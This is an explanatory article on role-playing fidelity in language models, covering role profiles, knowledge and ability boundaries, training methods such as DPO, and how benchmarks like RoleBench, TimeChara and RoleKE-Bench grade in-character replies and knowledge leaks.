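# Role-playing fidelity and instruction-following in language models

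## What a role asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it hold a conversation, answer questions and write code. Role-playing means telling the model to take on a role, which is the identity of someone in particular, such as a detective in a game or a pupil who has trouble with fractions. Role-playing fidelity is how well the model's replies fit that role, and instruction-following is how well they do what people have asked of the model. The two overlap, because "be this person" is itself an instruction, but they differ when somebody asks the person for something the person could not do.

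Several kinds of users need roles with limits. If a game character who speaks no Spanish can repeat what two strangers said in Spanish, the language barrier has no effect. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) points out that deduction games, stealth games and simulations of how information spreads all depend on who could have learned what. Novice teachers, who get few hours with real classes, also need such roles. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated pupils as a way to rehearse without risk, but a pupil who understands everything at once gives a teacher nothing to practise on. In customer service, the model only has to avoid certain subjects, without seeming ignorant of them. For example, a shop may not want its chatbot to discuss tax law, even though it probably could.

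### How the role reaches the model

A chat model receives its input as a series of labelled messages. The first is the system prompt, which the application's developer writes and the user usually never sees. User messages contain what the user types. The role normally goes in the system prompt, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, notes that even one sentence there changes the model's behaviour. In the guide's example, the system prompt sets up a coding assistant that specialises in Python, and the user message asks how to sort a list. For fuller roles, Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* recommends describing the character's personality, background and quirks, and listing likely situations with the expected responses.

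The labels vary between companies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI, so an outside developer's role would go in a "developer" message. Researchers mostly say "system prompt" for both. The labels also determine priority, so a developer's instruction overrides a user's when the two conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI kept this arrangement when it revised the document in October 2026, and users direct the model's work within the limits that developers set.

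### Evan Brightcode

A role profile is the text that describes a role. For example, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, to expand one-sentence descriptions of people into seven-part profiles for *RoleMRC*, a benchmark (a standard test) for role-playing and instruction-following. One of the profiles describes Evan Brightcode, "the Front-End Prodigy".

A front-end developer builds the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser, such as its layout and buttons. The back end is everything else, mainly the servers that send out the pages and the databases that store the information. Evan works in JavaScript, the main programming language of the browser, and in two popular JavaScript toolkits, React and Angular. He designs interfaces, makes pages load faster and checks that they work in every browser. He has a computer science degree, has mentored beginners and writes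 tutorials on his blog. He speaks enthusiastically but precisely, mixing jargon with everyday language. The profile ends with samples of his speech, some with stage directions in brackets. In one, he leans back and tells a learner not to worry if JavaScript doesn't make sense right away.

Two sentences under the heading "Ability and Knowledge Boundaries" describe Evan's limits. His expertise does not extend to back-end systems or server-side programming, and he "may not provide in-depth advice on database management or server configuration". This wording is loose, because "may not" could mean that he must not give the advice or only that he might not, and "in-depth" leaves room for shallow advice. The sentences don't mention medicine or cooking, so a reader has to infer that Evan is no authority on those either.

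Lu and colleagues made that inference by searching a large pool of questions for the one closest to each profile, which they counted as inside the role's knowledge, and the one furthest from it, which they counted as outside. Evan's furthest question is which foods raise a patient's platelet count. His closest is what a "full-stack" developer is (someone who works on both the front end and the back end). Evan can surely explain the term but could not do the job, and the profile's single heading covers both facts.

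### Four demands on one reply

Suppose a user tells Evan that a website's orders page takes six seconds to load and that the database causes the whole delay, then asks what to do about it. The profile places at least four demands on the answer: identity, role style, a knowledge boundary and an ability limit. A model can meet any one of these and still fail another.

Identity requires the model to reply as Evan. The following reply matches his voice but fails on identity because it presents the speaker as an AI model rather than Evan: "Ooh, a slow page, my favourite kind of puzzle! I'm an AI model, so I've never shipped a site myself, but let's get that spinner off your screen."

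Role style is the manner of speaking that the profile calls for. Suppose a model is playing Evan Brightcode, who writes friendly tutorials in his spare time but doesn't know database management. Asked about databases, it replies, "I am Evan Brightcode. Database management lies outside my area of expertise. Please consult a qualified specialist." The reply is right about who Evan is and what he can't do, but it is too formal and impersonal for someone who writes friendly tutorials.

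The knowledge boundary is the line between facts the role could know and facts it could not. Suppose Evan replies, "Easy one! Postgres only sweeps up dead rows once there are fifty of them plus a fifth of the table, so yours is probably wading through junk." The voice is fine again, and the figure matches the usual default of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. The accuracy is the problem, because Evan shouldn't know an obscure server setting offhand. A real front-end developer might have picked it up somewhere, though, and Evan's profile is too loose to show whether he would have. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test with 40 real and fictional characters, also separates this demand from style, requiring a model both to imitate the character's manner and to respect what the character could know.

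A model playing a character has to recall what the character could know and refuse questions about what the character could not. *Staying In Character* (2026) scores both skills, using characters from eight novels. A model playing Evan would fail if it declined a question about React, just as it would if it lectured on databases.

The ability limit separates tasks the role could carry out from tasks at which it should fail or struggle. It is distinct from the limit on knowledge. If the user pastes in the slow database query and the relevant pages of the manual, Evan has every fact he needs. Suppose he replies, "Databases aren't my thing, but going by your manual, here's the query rewritten with a partial index. Six seconds should drop to about forty milliseconds." He has used only facts available to him, but he has done a specialist's work at the first attempt. Someone with his background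 would more likely misread the manual, or get halfway and ask for help.

A reply leaks when it uses knowledge or skill the role should not have, as the last two of these replies do. A single reply can meet all four demands: "Ah, that one's past my side of the browser! I can see the request go out and come back late, but for what happens in between you'll want a back-end person. Meanwhile, let's put up a placeholder so your visitors aren't staring at a blank page." This reply is in character for Evan and gives the user some help, but it doesn't fix the slow database.

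### Why the model answers anyway

The model behind Evan could have fixed it. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can produce that fact when asked, and a current model can produce database settings as readily as React code. Evan's profile adds a description of him to the model's input but removes none of this knowledge. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: people ask a broadly capable model to behave like someone with partial knowledge, and it cannot "unknow" the rest. They are writing about simulated pupils, but much the same applies to Evan.

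Training adds a second pressure. A freshly trained model only continues text, and developers commonly turn it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with good replies and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make each successive word of those replies more probable.

Preference optimization then works from pairs: two replies to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, without first building a separate model to score replies. For each pair it minimises

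loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(better) / π₀(better) ) − log( π(worse) / π₀(worse) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The constant β, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

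What a model learns depends on how the replies in its training examples differ. In the pairs that Lu and colleagues built for questions outside a role's knowledge, the worse reply can be a flat apology that the question is beyond the speaker's knowledge and skills, and the better reply is the same apology in the role's own voice. Because both replies decline, the model can learn a lot about style from such a pair but very little about when to decline, which it has to learn from other examples.

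Training for a general assistant mostly rewards full and correct answers. Developers also teach models to refuse, but mainly when a request could cause harm or the model can't answer the question. The database question is harmless, and the model can answer it. The 2025 *Model Spec* lets the assistant leave an instruction unfulfilled when the task is beyond its capabilities, but this refers to the assistant's own capabilities, which are much greater than Evan's. To play him well, the model has to withhold a good answer from somebody who wants it, based on two vague sentences in a profile.

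Han and colleagues found that models often correctly state that a character could not know about something, and then still answer questions about it when speaking as that character. But when Zhang tested six proprietary models on speech that a character could not hear or understand, five rarely revealed it in the main experiment.

### How researchers grade replies

The older way of grading compares a reply with a reference answer prepared in advance. BLEU, from 2002, measures what share of the short word sequences in the reply also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from 2004, was designed to measure how much of the reference occurs in the reply. One version measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both metrics take little compute and give the same score every time.

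Word-overlap scores are poorly suited to role-playing because a character can answer in many ways, and the scores favor the wording that happens to be in the reference. Suppose a model plays Evan, a front-end developer, and the reference reply to a database question is "Sorry, databases are outside my lane." The reply "Sorry, databases are inside my lane" matches five of the six words but means the opposite. "I only build front ends; ask a back-end engineer" is a good refusal but matches none of them.

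Researchers have therefore turned to LLM judges, language models that grade another model's replies. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and a written criterion, and returns a score. For role style, Lu and colleagues ask for a 1 if the reply has the main characteristics of the character's speaking style and a 0 if it lacks them. The judge needs no reference answer, so it doesn't penalise a reply for unexpected wording. But the judge is also a language model, and it can misread the criterion or favour text that resembles its own. Lu and colleagues, whose data came from gpt-4o, chose gpt-4-turbo as judge to reduce such bias, but a model from the same company may not be different enough.

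A short program can check some instructions without a judge. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 items that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, tests such instructions and remains the usual reference for them. Lu and colleagues attach extra rules to some of their questions, and a program can reliably check only some of these rules. It can verify that a reply has fewer than five words or contains no punctuation marks, but it can't reliably tell whether a reply includes a metaphor or a joke.

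A program can't easily check most of Evan's four demands, just as it can't easily check the metaphor. Researchers can make the knowledge boundary checkable with multiple-choice questions. Both Han and colleagues and *Staying In Character* offer four substantive answers plus an option to decline, so a program only has to check which option the model picked. But this test has the model pick an option where Evan would have talked, and a model that picks correctly may still give the answer away in conversation.

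## Role style: teaching a model to sound like someone

Role style includes catchphrases, sentence length and rudeness. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into two requirements. The reply should contain expressions the character commonly uses, and it should match the tone and grammar of the character's sample dialogue. In the paper's example, a pirate should say "matey" and "ahoy" but also sound gruff. A polite paragraph that ends in "matey" meets only the first requirement.

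Personality covers lasting tendencies in what a person feels and chooses. Evan Brightcode, the front-end developer from the last section, could be just as patient with beginners if he wrote in short, dry sentences instead of chatty ones. Xintao Wang and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called *InCharacter* to test the personality of role-playing models by interviewing them. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) interpret that work as showing that copying a character's language is not enough to reproduce the character's psychology.

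*CharacterEval*, which Quan Tu and colleagues published in 2024, also scores knowledge separately from style. It has 1,785 Chinese dialogues with 77 characters from novels and scripts. One score measures whether a character's speech fits his habits of expression, another measures whether his gestures fit, and three more cover what he knows.

### Learning from scripts

One way to give a model a character's voice is to show it lines the character has already spoken. For *ChatHaruhi* (2023), Cheng Li and colleagues collected dialogue from scripts and put scenes resembling the user's message into the prompt for the model to imitate. For *CharacterGLM* (2023), Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on dialogues paired with character descriptions, so that a user could set up a new character by describing one.

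Raw script lines make poor training examples. "Bravo, Lestrade. Have a cigar" is in Sherlock Holmes's voice, but it depends on the scene and doesn't show a model how Holmes would answer a question. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, directly on script conversations, it imitated characters worse than before. They attributed this to noise in the scripts. They instead had a stronger model write training examples by answering ordinary questions in the character's voice.

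*Ditto* (2024), by Keming Lu and colleagues, trained a model to role-play without using a stronger model. The model received a character's profile, answered questions as that character, and then trained on its own answers. The reasoning was that a model has read about so many people that it can already speak as most of them, so training only has to make it do so reliably. The method can't easily teach a voice that the model already gets wrong.

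### RoleBench, step by step

*RoleLLM* introduced RoleBench, a dataset of 100 roles and 168,093 samples that served as both training material and a test.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the main characters in film and television scripts and rate how distinctive their speech was. They kept 95 English-speaking roles and five Chinese ones, among them Jack Sparrow, Hannibal Lecter and the Monkey King. For each English role, GPT-4 wrote a description and catchphrases, which the researchers checked, and a program extracted the character's dialogue from the script.

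The researchers next took 2,979 general questions, unrelated to any character, from public collections. To answer them in each character's style, they built RoleGPT, which is GPT-4 with the character's description in its system prompt and five relevant exchanges from the script as earlier turns of the conversation. When Lecter is asked how many items are in a list of three fruits, he replies "Three, my dear" and admires the selection. RoleGPT wrote six replies for every pairing of role and question. The researchers used five as reference answers and the sixth as RoleGPT's own entry in the test.

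For questions about the characters themselves, the researchers fed pieces of each profile to GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, which wrote a question and an answer and rated whether the question was complete and factual. They dropped low-rated pairs and near-duplicates, which left 20,484 samples alongside 147,609 general ones. Finally, they deleted refusals, replies that were cut off, and replies in which the model said it was an AI.

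A model's reply can therefore face three kinds of reference answer. The plain reference answers a general question with no role-playing, and overlap with it is meant to show accuracy. The in-style reference answers the same question in the character's voice. The role-specific reference answers a question about the character's life or expertise. Wang and colleagues measured overlap with ROUGE-L, the metric based on the longest series of words that two texts share in order. They also trained LLaMA-7B on each half of the data separately:

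| Model | Plain | In style | Role-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGPT | 53.2 | 57.6 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, no role training | 12.3 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| Trained on general questions only | 39.2 | 35.7 | 21.4 |
| Trained on role-specific questions only | 27.6 | 25.1 | 28.2 |
| Trained on both (RoleLLaMA) | 37.6 | 32.9 | 38.1 |

Training on the general questions nearly tripled the in-style score but lowered the role-specific one, so a model can get better at talking like Jack Sparrow while getting worse at answering questions about him. For ten characters that the researchers held out of training, the in-style score rose from 13.2 to 41.3 after training, while the role-specific score hardly changed, from 25.5 to 25.7. A description and some catchphrases are enough for the model to imitate a new character's voice, but they don't supply the character's memories.

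The in-style column, however, measures more than voice. LLaMA-7B had never learned to follow instructions, and its plain score rose as steeply as its in-style score. Much of the apparent gain in style may come from the model learning to answer the question.

### Why word overlap misses the voice

The balanced form of ROUGE-L is 2L / (m + n), where L is the length of the longest shared series and m and n are the lengths of the two texts, all in words. Suppose the question is whether a list of weights runs from heaviest to lightest, and the ten-word reference answer, in a pirate's voice, is "Aye, they be in order from heaviest to lightest, savvy?"

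One model replies, "Yes, they are in order from heaviest to lightest." Seven of its nine words appear in the reference in the same order, so it scores 14/19, or 0.74, even though it sounds nothing like a pirate. Another replies, "Heaviest first and lightest last, matey, shipshape as ye like!" This is correct and clearly sounds like a pirate, but only "heaviest" and "lightest" match, so it scores 4/20, or 0.20.

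Having several references helps a little, since one of them might include "shipshape". But RoleGPT generated all five of RoleBench's in-style references as well as the replies that scored 57.6, so part of that score comes from GPT-4's output resembling other GPT-4 output.

Human and GPT-4 preferences didn't match the metric. RoleLLaMA's in-style score was 25 points lower than RoleGPT's, yet three graduate students preferred RoleLLaMA's replies 52% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 56% of the time. Character.AI, a commercial role-playing service, scored higher than RoleLLaMA on in-style overlap, 41.9 to 32.9, but the students preferred it to RoleGPT in only 30% of comparisons. The comparisons included role-specific questions, on which RoleLLaMA does well, so they don't test voice alone either.

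Researchers have mostly moved on from this design. *CoSER* (2025), by Xintao Wang and colleagues, went back to novels for its characters, about 18,000 of them, but kept the situation around each conversation. It tests models by having them act out whole scenes for an LLM judge. Newer models also need less teaching. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), Jun, Choi and colleagues gave five recent open models only a profile, and the models averaged between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5 on *PersonaGym*, an interview test that grades linguistic habits and four other qualities.

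### Ordinary people

RoleBench contains only characters whose speech GPT-4 judged distinctive. Shi and colleagues wanted people without such distinctive speech, so they had a language model turn blog posts into 1,000 profiles, with names and private details replaced. Each test run draws ten of these profiles and generates a scene for each. The model under test plays the main person, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, plays the others and keeps track of the surroundings. Three LLM judges then score eight qualities from 1 to 5, including emotional expression and staying in character, and a fourth model settles large disagreements.

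GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 3.96, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the lowest, 3.09. The judge panel's overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The panel added little, since Qwen3-32B as the only judge reached 0.67 and was closer than the panel to human ratings on four of the eight qualities.

In the transcripts, Caleb Black is a bank clerk choosing between two phones, and Henry Long is a supermarket owner choosing tyres. Both are supposed to hesitate in an unremarkable way. GPT-5.1 kept their scenes coherent but exaggerated one trait at the expense of the rest. Its Caleb, who should care about value for money, worried mostly about what colleagues would think of his phone. Its Henry, supposedly thoughtful and hesitant, blocked another customer's way and flattened a warranty sheet with his palm "as if marking territory". Qwen3-32B's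 Henry repeatedly took the same leather notebook out of his pocket, and Qwen3-1.7B's remarked on "the room's calibrated rhythm" in a tyre shop.

Models did better with Olivia Washington, a songwriter patching up a friendship, and Paige Jenkins, who is waiting anxiously in a bistro for her long-distance boyfriend. Shi and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with ordinary, psychologically subtle characters than with dramatic ones. They say this is because Olivia can put her feelings into a song and Paige can push a letter across the table, while mild indecision gives a model nothing as visible to describe.

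This is plausible, but it is based on four people, chosen because models had done badly or well with them. Paige's job, teaching kindergarten, is also about as ordinary as owning a supermarket, so the difference may lie more in the scene than in the person.

Another possible explanation is that famous characters appear in the models' training data and Henry does not. The study by Jun and colleagues is relevant here because it varies one feature of a profile at a time. They wrote profiles in a single format for 109 characters from well-known works and 102 invented ones, then rewrote every profile as prose. They also classified 106 of the characters as moral and 105 as immoral. They then tested the models with the *PersonaGym* interviews and with three-character scenes under *CoSER*'s rules.

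A character's fame made almost no difference to the scores. Known and invented characters scored within 0.07 points of each other in the interviews. In the scenes, all five models scored somewhat higher with invented characters, but only one of those gaps was statistically significant. The format of the profile also made almost no difference. Immoral characters, however, scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones in the interviews and 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in the scenes, where averages ran from about 19 to 45. Scores also dropped sharply when the researchers rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, so the gap comes from the content of the profile rather than the identity of the character.

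With a full profile, a model doesn't seem to need prior knowledge of a character, so Henry's problem is probably not that he is unknown. These profiles averaged almost 600 words, though, and a model given only a two-line description might well play an invented character worse than Sherlock Holmes.

### Weighting a profile as the model writes

Most of a long profile is irrelevant at any given moment. In *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to identify which attributes are currently relevant and strengthen their influence as the model generates text, without any training.

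The model first drafts a reply using the whole profile. The method then removes one attribute at a time and checks how much less probable the same draft becomes:

importance = log [ P(draft | whole profile) / P(draft | profile without the attribute) ]

Suppose Evan is explaining a broken button to a learner, and the draft reply has a probability of 0.008 given his whole profile, 0.002 without "enthusiastic" and 0.0078 without his computer science degree. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters. Taking the natural logarithm of each ratio gives enthusiasm an importance of 1.39 and the degree 0.03. In one of the paper's own cases, a sitcom character's personality and special skills score highest when she jokes about martial arts, while her views on life and education score highest when she gives a friend advice.

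The model then writes its actual reply. For each candidate next word, the method compares the word's probability with and without each of the two most important attributes. The log of that ratio, summed over the current word and the one before it, is the attribute's reward r. The rewards combine into one number, R, with the importances I as weights:

R = (I₁r₁ + I₂r₂) / √(r₁² + r₂²)

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

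For given importances, R is largest when the rewards are proportional to them, so strengthening both attributes indiscriminately does not help. The constant β, which Liu and colleagues set to 1, controls how far the result may drift from the model's normal output.

They tested the method on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, comparing it with the same profile used as an ordinary prompt. With GPT-4o judging the *CharacterEval* comparisons, the method won 49% and lost 39% on Qwen2.5-7B, and won 39% and lost 31% on LLaMA-3-8B. *CharacterEval*'s score for speech style rose from 2.94 to 3.01 on the Qwen model and from 2.53 to 2.96 on the LLaMA model. Replacing a one-adjective prompt with a full profile had already raised the Qwen model's score from 2.38 to 2.94. Most of that model's gain therefore came from writing a good profile, which doesn't require running the model several times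 for every word.

It is also unclear whether the method would help Henry. One of his traits crowded out the others, and strengthening two attributes at a time could make that worse. Liu and colleagues tested the method on fictional characters and single personality traits, but not on hesitant shoppers like Henry.

### What a good voice can hide

A convincing voice can hide a failure to meet any of the other three demands, and *RoleLLM* itself contains examples. When RoleGPT, playing Jack Sparrow, is asked for his most prized possession, it names his compass in convincing pirate English. But it adds that the compass "once belonged to the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow", as if Sparrow were someone else. Wang and colleagues fault the reply only for choosing the compass over the ship.

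The model playing the Monkey King gets his swagger exactly right but gives him knowledge he couldn't have, and the swagger makes this error easy to miss. The character comes from a sixteenth-century Chinese novel, and chemists first made hydrogen peroxide in 1818. Yet when a user asks how hydrogen peroxide kills bacteria, he laughs that the question can't stump him and explains that it is a strong oxidiser that destroys cell walls and membranes.

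RoleBench encourages leaks of this sort. Its 95 English-speaking roles and 1,500 English general questions allow 142,500 pairings, and the dataset has 140,225 English general samples, so nearly every role answers nearly every question. Fred Flintstone and Stephen Hawking get the same tasks. Because RoleBench omits refusals and scores replies against a correct plain answer, a model scores higher by solving a problem in Flintstone's voice, whether or not Flintstone could have solved it. Training on such data therefore teaches a model to ignore the limits of a character's abilities.

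Later methods also show that speech style can improve while knowledge does not. When Liu and colleagues' weighting raised the speech-style scores, accuracy about the character's knowledge fell on both models, from 2.96 to 2.93 and from 2.72 to 2.68. The drops are small, but a reader who noticed only the livelier voice would assume that accuracy had improved too.

The clearest measured case comes from Jun and colleagues, who compared the open model OLMo-3.1-32B before and after preference optimization. In scenes dominated by immoral characters, the score for how natural and engaging the story was rose from 26.7 to 40.0, while the score for faithfulness to the characters' profiles fell from 13.4 to 7.0. Storytelling is broader than role style, but a grader who judged by prose quality would have preferred the less faithful version.

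Jun and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B both with each character's full profile and with the immoral parts removed, and shifted its word choices towards those the full profile made more likely. The faithfulness score in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4, while the storytelling score barely changed, from 41.7 to 42.0.

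## Knowledge boundaries: facts the role could not have learned

The Monkey King's lecture on hydrogen peroxide came from the model's parameters, since the prompt contained no chemistry. Leaks from this source are hard to stop because a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, whereas the hidden facts that Zhang tested could be left out of the prompt.

### Where the boundary runs

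A historical period gives the clearest boundary. Shakespeare died in 1616, so he can't know what a smartphone is. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking an ancient Roman to write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. A model playing the Roman should express confusion. If it starts coding instead, the paper calls this character hallucination.

Characters also can't learn facts from other fictional worlds. Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, could not know who murdered Harry Potter's parents, although almost any model could generate the answer.

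Within a single story, what a character knows changes as the plot advances. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) gives the example of Harry Potter, who shouldn't mention in his fifth year at school that he will marry Ginny Weasley. Characters can also know different things at the same point in the story. When Harry receives an Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in his first year, his friend Ron is there, but their friend Hermione isn't. If asked whether they saw it happen, Ron should say yes and Hermione should say no.

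The vaguest boundary is a role's field of expertise. Evan Brightcode, the front-end developer, has never studied what raises a patient's platelet count, but he could have read about it. RoleMRC labels questions as inside or outside a role's knowledge, but few other benchmarks isolate this boundary. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2024) draws on 361 academic sub-disciplines for questions beyond a character's understanding. However, most of its nine characters are historical figures such as Socrates and Newton, and the fields Socrates doesn't know are usually ones that didn't exist in his lifetime.

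### What the role should say

The right reply depends on how much of the question the role understands. If the question mentions something the role has never encountered, the role should be puzzled. For example, if a user asks Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies, he might reply, "What manner of thing is a smartphone?"

A role that understands a question but never learned the answer should refuse to answer. In *Dracula*, Lucy decides to imitate her friend Mina's diary-keeping and records this in her private diary. If someone asks her friend Dr Seward whom Lucy was imitating, he should say that he doesn't know.

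When a question contains a mistake that the character would recognize, the character should correct it. For example, if a user asks first-year Harry Potter how he became a Slytherin, he should answer that he is in Gryffindor.

A character who refuses a question by saying "That is after my era" still leaks knowledge the role could not have. To place the smartphone after his own time, Shakespeare would have to know roughly when smartphones appeared. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) makes the same mistake in its ideal reply for Gandalf when a user asks about the Potter murders: "The story of Harry Potter is not part of my world or knowledge." The user had only mentioned a person whose parents were killed, so Gandalf could not know that this person belongs to a story.

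A practical check is to look for anything in the reply that the user didn't supply and the role couldn't know. GPT-3.5 fails this check in an example from Zhang and colleagues. Playing Isaac Newton, it denies that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time but then refers to her work in chemistry.

Another of their examples is harder to judge. They asked Martin Luther King, played by LLaMA3-8B, whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. He replied that he was not, repeated the description of van Rossum and named his real father. The researchers count this as a failure because King shows no confusion about a programming language that didn't exist in his lifetime. The reply is unconvincing, but it contains nothing King couldn't have known, since everything he says about Python came from the user and he certainly knew who his father was.

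### Small errors are harder to notice

King's question comes from RoleKE-Bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built to compare false details with unknown topics. They collected 495 true statements about nine characters from Wikipedia-based material, and GPT-4o altered each one in two ways. One statement says that a relative, Franz Rovantini, taught Beethoven the violin and viola. The first kind of alteration replaces Rovantini with Beethoven's friend Karl Amenda, a mistake Beethoven should notice. The second kind introduces something the character could never have heard of, such as Python. The researchers turned the altered statements into 990 questions and put them to 21 models. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 judged the replies.

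GPT-4o corrected 44% of the false details and responded suitably to 52% of the unknown topics. LLaMA3-70B did best on the unknown topics, at 65%, but corrected only 33% of the false details. Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller LLaMA3-8B internally represented a slightly false question almost exactly as it represented the true version. Naming the wrong violin teacher hardly changes a question, but a mention of Python in the life of Martin Luther King is clearly out of place.

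The two errors also need different remedies, as the results for GPT-3.5 show:

| Help given to GPT-3.5 | False details corrected | Unknown topics handled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 25% |
| Passages about the character from Wikipedia | 47% | 28% |
| Example questions with good replies | 26% | 61% |
| Both | 64% | 82% |
| The researchers' own method | 74% | 86% |

The model can learn from the passages who taught Beethoven. They can't help much with Python, because biographies of King don't mention that he had never heard of it. Examples help there by showing the model what a puzzled reply looks like. In the researchers' own method, the model first restates who the character is, recalls related memories and checks them against Wikipedia. Then, again guided by examples, it writes down its doubts about the question before answering.

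### Training a model to be bewildered

Shao and colleagues tried to train this puzzlement into the model. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B for each of nine characters, so that Caesar's model would not learn Beethoven's memories. They gave GPT-3.5 passages from a character's Wikipedia page and had it suggest scenes that probably happened, then expand them into scripts with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. They produced an average of about 1,600 scenes per character.

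Shao and colleagues added a small set of "protective scenes", in which an inquisitive visitor keeps pressing the character about something outside the character's knowledge, and the character stays ignorant and bewildered. They observed that fine-tuning on these few scenes was enough for the models to feign ignorance on new questions as well.

They describe this as teaching the model to forget, but their other word, "pretend", is probably more accurate. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compared Llama 3.3 70B's outputs with its internal representation of which statements are true. Supervised fine-tuning on a persona changed the outputs, but it didn't make the model internally represent falsehoods from the persona's era as more true or modern truths as less true. Some other kinds of training did. If protective scenes work like that persona training, the model trained to play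 Caesar still contains knowledge of Python, and a question unlike those in the scenes might bring it out.

Training a model per character also becomes impractical when the boundary moves with the plot. *TimeChara* has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, set at 219 points in the stories, so Ahn and colleagues relied on prompts. In the basic prompt, they named the character and the moment and told the model not to mention anything that happened later. They tested it on 600 of the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply using a note on what the character should know at that point.

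GPT-4o answered correctly on 90% of questions about events at which the character was present, but on only 46% of questions about events in the character's future. Giving GPT-4 Turbo passages from the novels lowered its score on future events from 46.5% to 33.5%, presumably because some passages came from later chapters. Leaving out the later passages raised the score only to 50%, so most of the remaining leaks of future events must have come from what the model already knew.

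Splitting the task into two steps produced a much larger gain. The model first identified the book and chapter of the event in question. If the event lay in the character's future, a warning was added to the prompt before the model replied in character. GPT-4o's score on future events then rose from 46% to 94.5%. The model could evidently work out which events were still to come, but it often didn't do so while speaking as Harry. However, mistaken warnings lowered its score from 90% to 83% on events the character had attended.

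The same experiment exposed a bias in the grading. GPT-4 Turbo also rated how well each reply matched the character's personality, on a scale from 1 to 7, and GPT-4o's rating fell from 6.26 to 6.02 when it leaked less. Ahn and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's preference for talkative replies, regardless of whether the character could know what they contain. Tuning a model on such ratings would therefore reward it for leaking.

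### Refusal inside the model

Liu and colleagues, whose model showed too much knowledge of Harry Potter when playing Gandalf, extended the questions in *TimeChara* and looked inside the model for the cause of these failures. They asked it four kinds of question that Gandalf should not simply answer. Some concern another fictional world. Some contradict his profile, for example by calling him omnipotent. Others claim that he did something he never did in the book, or ask about an event at which he wasn't present.

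GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, and the researchers averaged the results. As a role-player, GPT-4o scored 1.99 on other fictional worlds and 1.81 on contradictions of the profile. Its score fell to 1.49 on false claims about the story and 1.38 on events the character had missed. All the other models showed a similar drop. The profile is in the prompt, so a model can detect contradictions of it there, but it needs detailed recall of the novel to detect that Gandalf was absent from a particular scene.

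A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from these numbers whether the role should refuse a question. The probes worked well on questions that clashed with the prompt and less well on questions that clashed with the story. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, the model tended to answer questions in one region directly and refuse those in another. Many of the questions that Gandalf should have refused lay in or near the region for direct answers.

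Liu and colleagues address this by editing the model's representation of a problematic question while the model is running, moving it towards the region associated with refusal. They report that this increased refusals where they were due and preserved the model's general role-playing ability. However, if the model represents a scene that Gandalf missed in almost the same way as one he attended, an edit strong enough to make it refuse questions about the first could also make it refuse questions about the second.

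*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared 213 matched sets of prompts and concluded that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety begin with the same general commitment to refuse, which the model then makes specific. Pushing a role towards refusal in general might therefore also make a wizard sound like a cautious assistant instead of a wizard who doesn't understand the question.

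### Giving the role its own memory

*Staying In Character* instead controls what the model can look up. Before any conversation starts, a language model divides a novel into scenes and builds a memory for each main character. One part contains first-person summaries of the scenes the character took part in. Another contains individual facts from the novel, each with a list of the characters who could know it. A third contains examples of how the character speaks in different moods.

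A character may know a fact from taking part in an event or watching it, from belonging to a group in which the fact is public, or because everyone in that world knows it. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for instance, the fact that Drebber went to Euston Station is labelled as known to Stangerson, who travelled with him, and Jefferson Hope, who followed them. This example also shows how hard the labelling is, because Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson hear the fact when Hope confesses, so they know it too by the end of that scene.

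When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant scenes from the character's past. It then writes follow-up questions about missing details and searches only the facts that list the character's name. It repeats this until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit. If the memory still doesn't support an answer, the system prompts the model to admit this in the character's voice.

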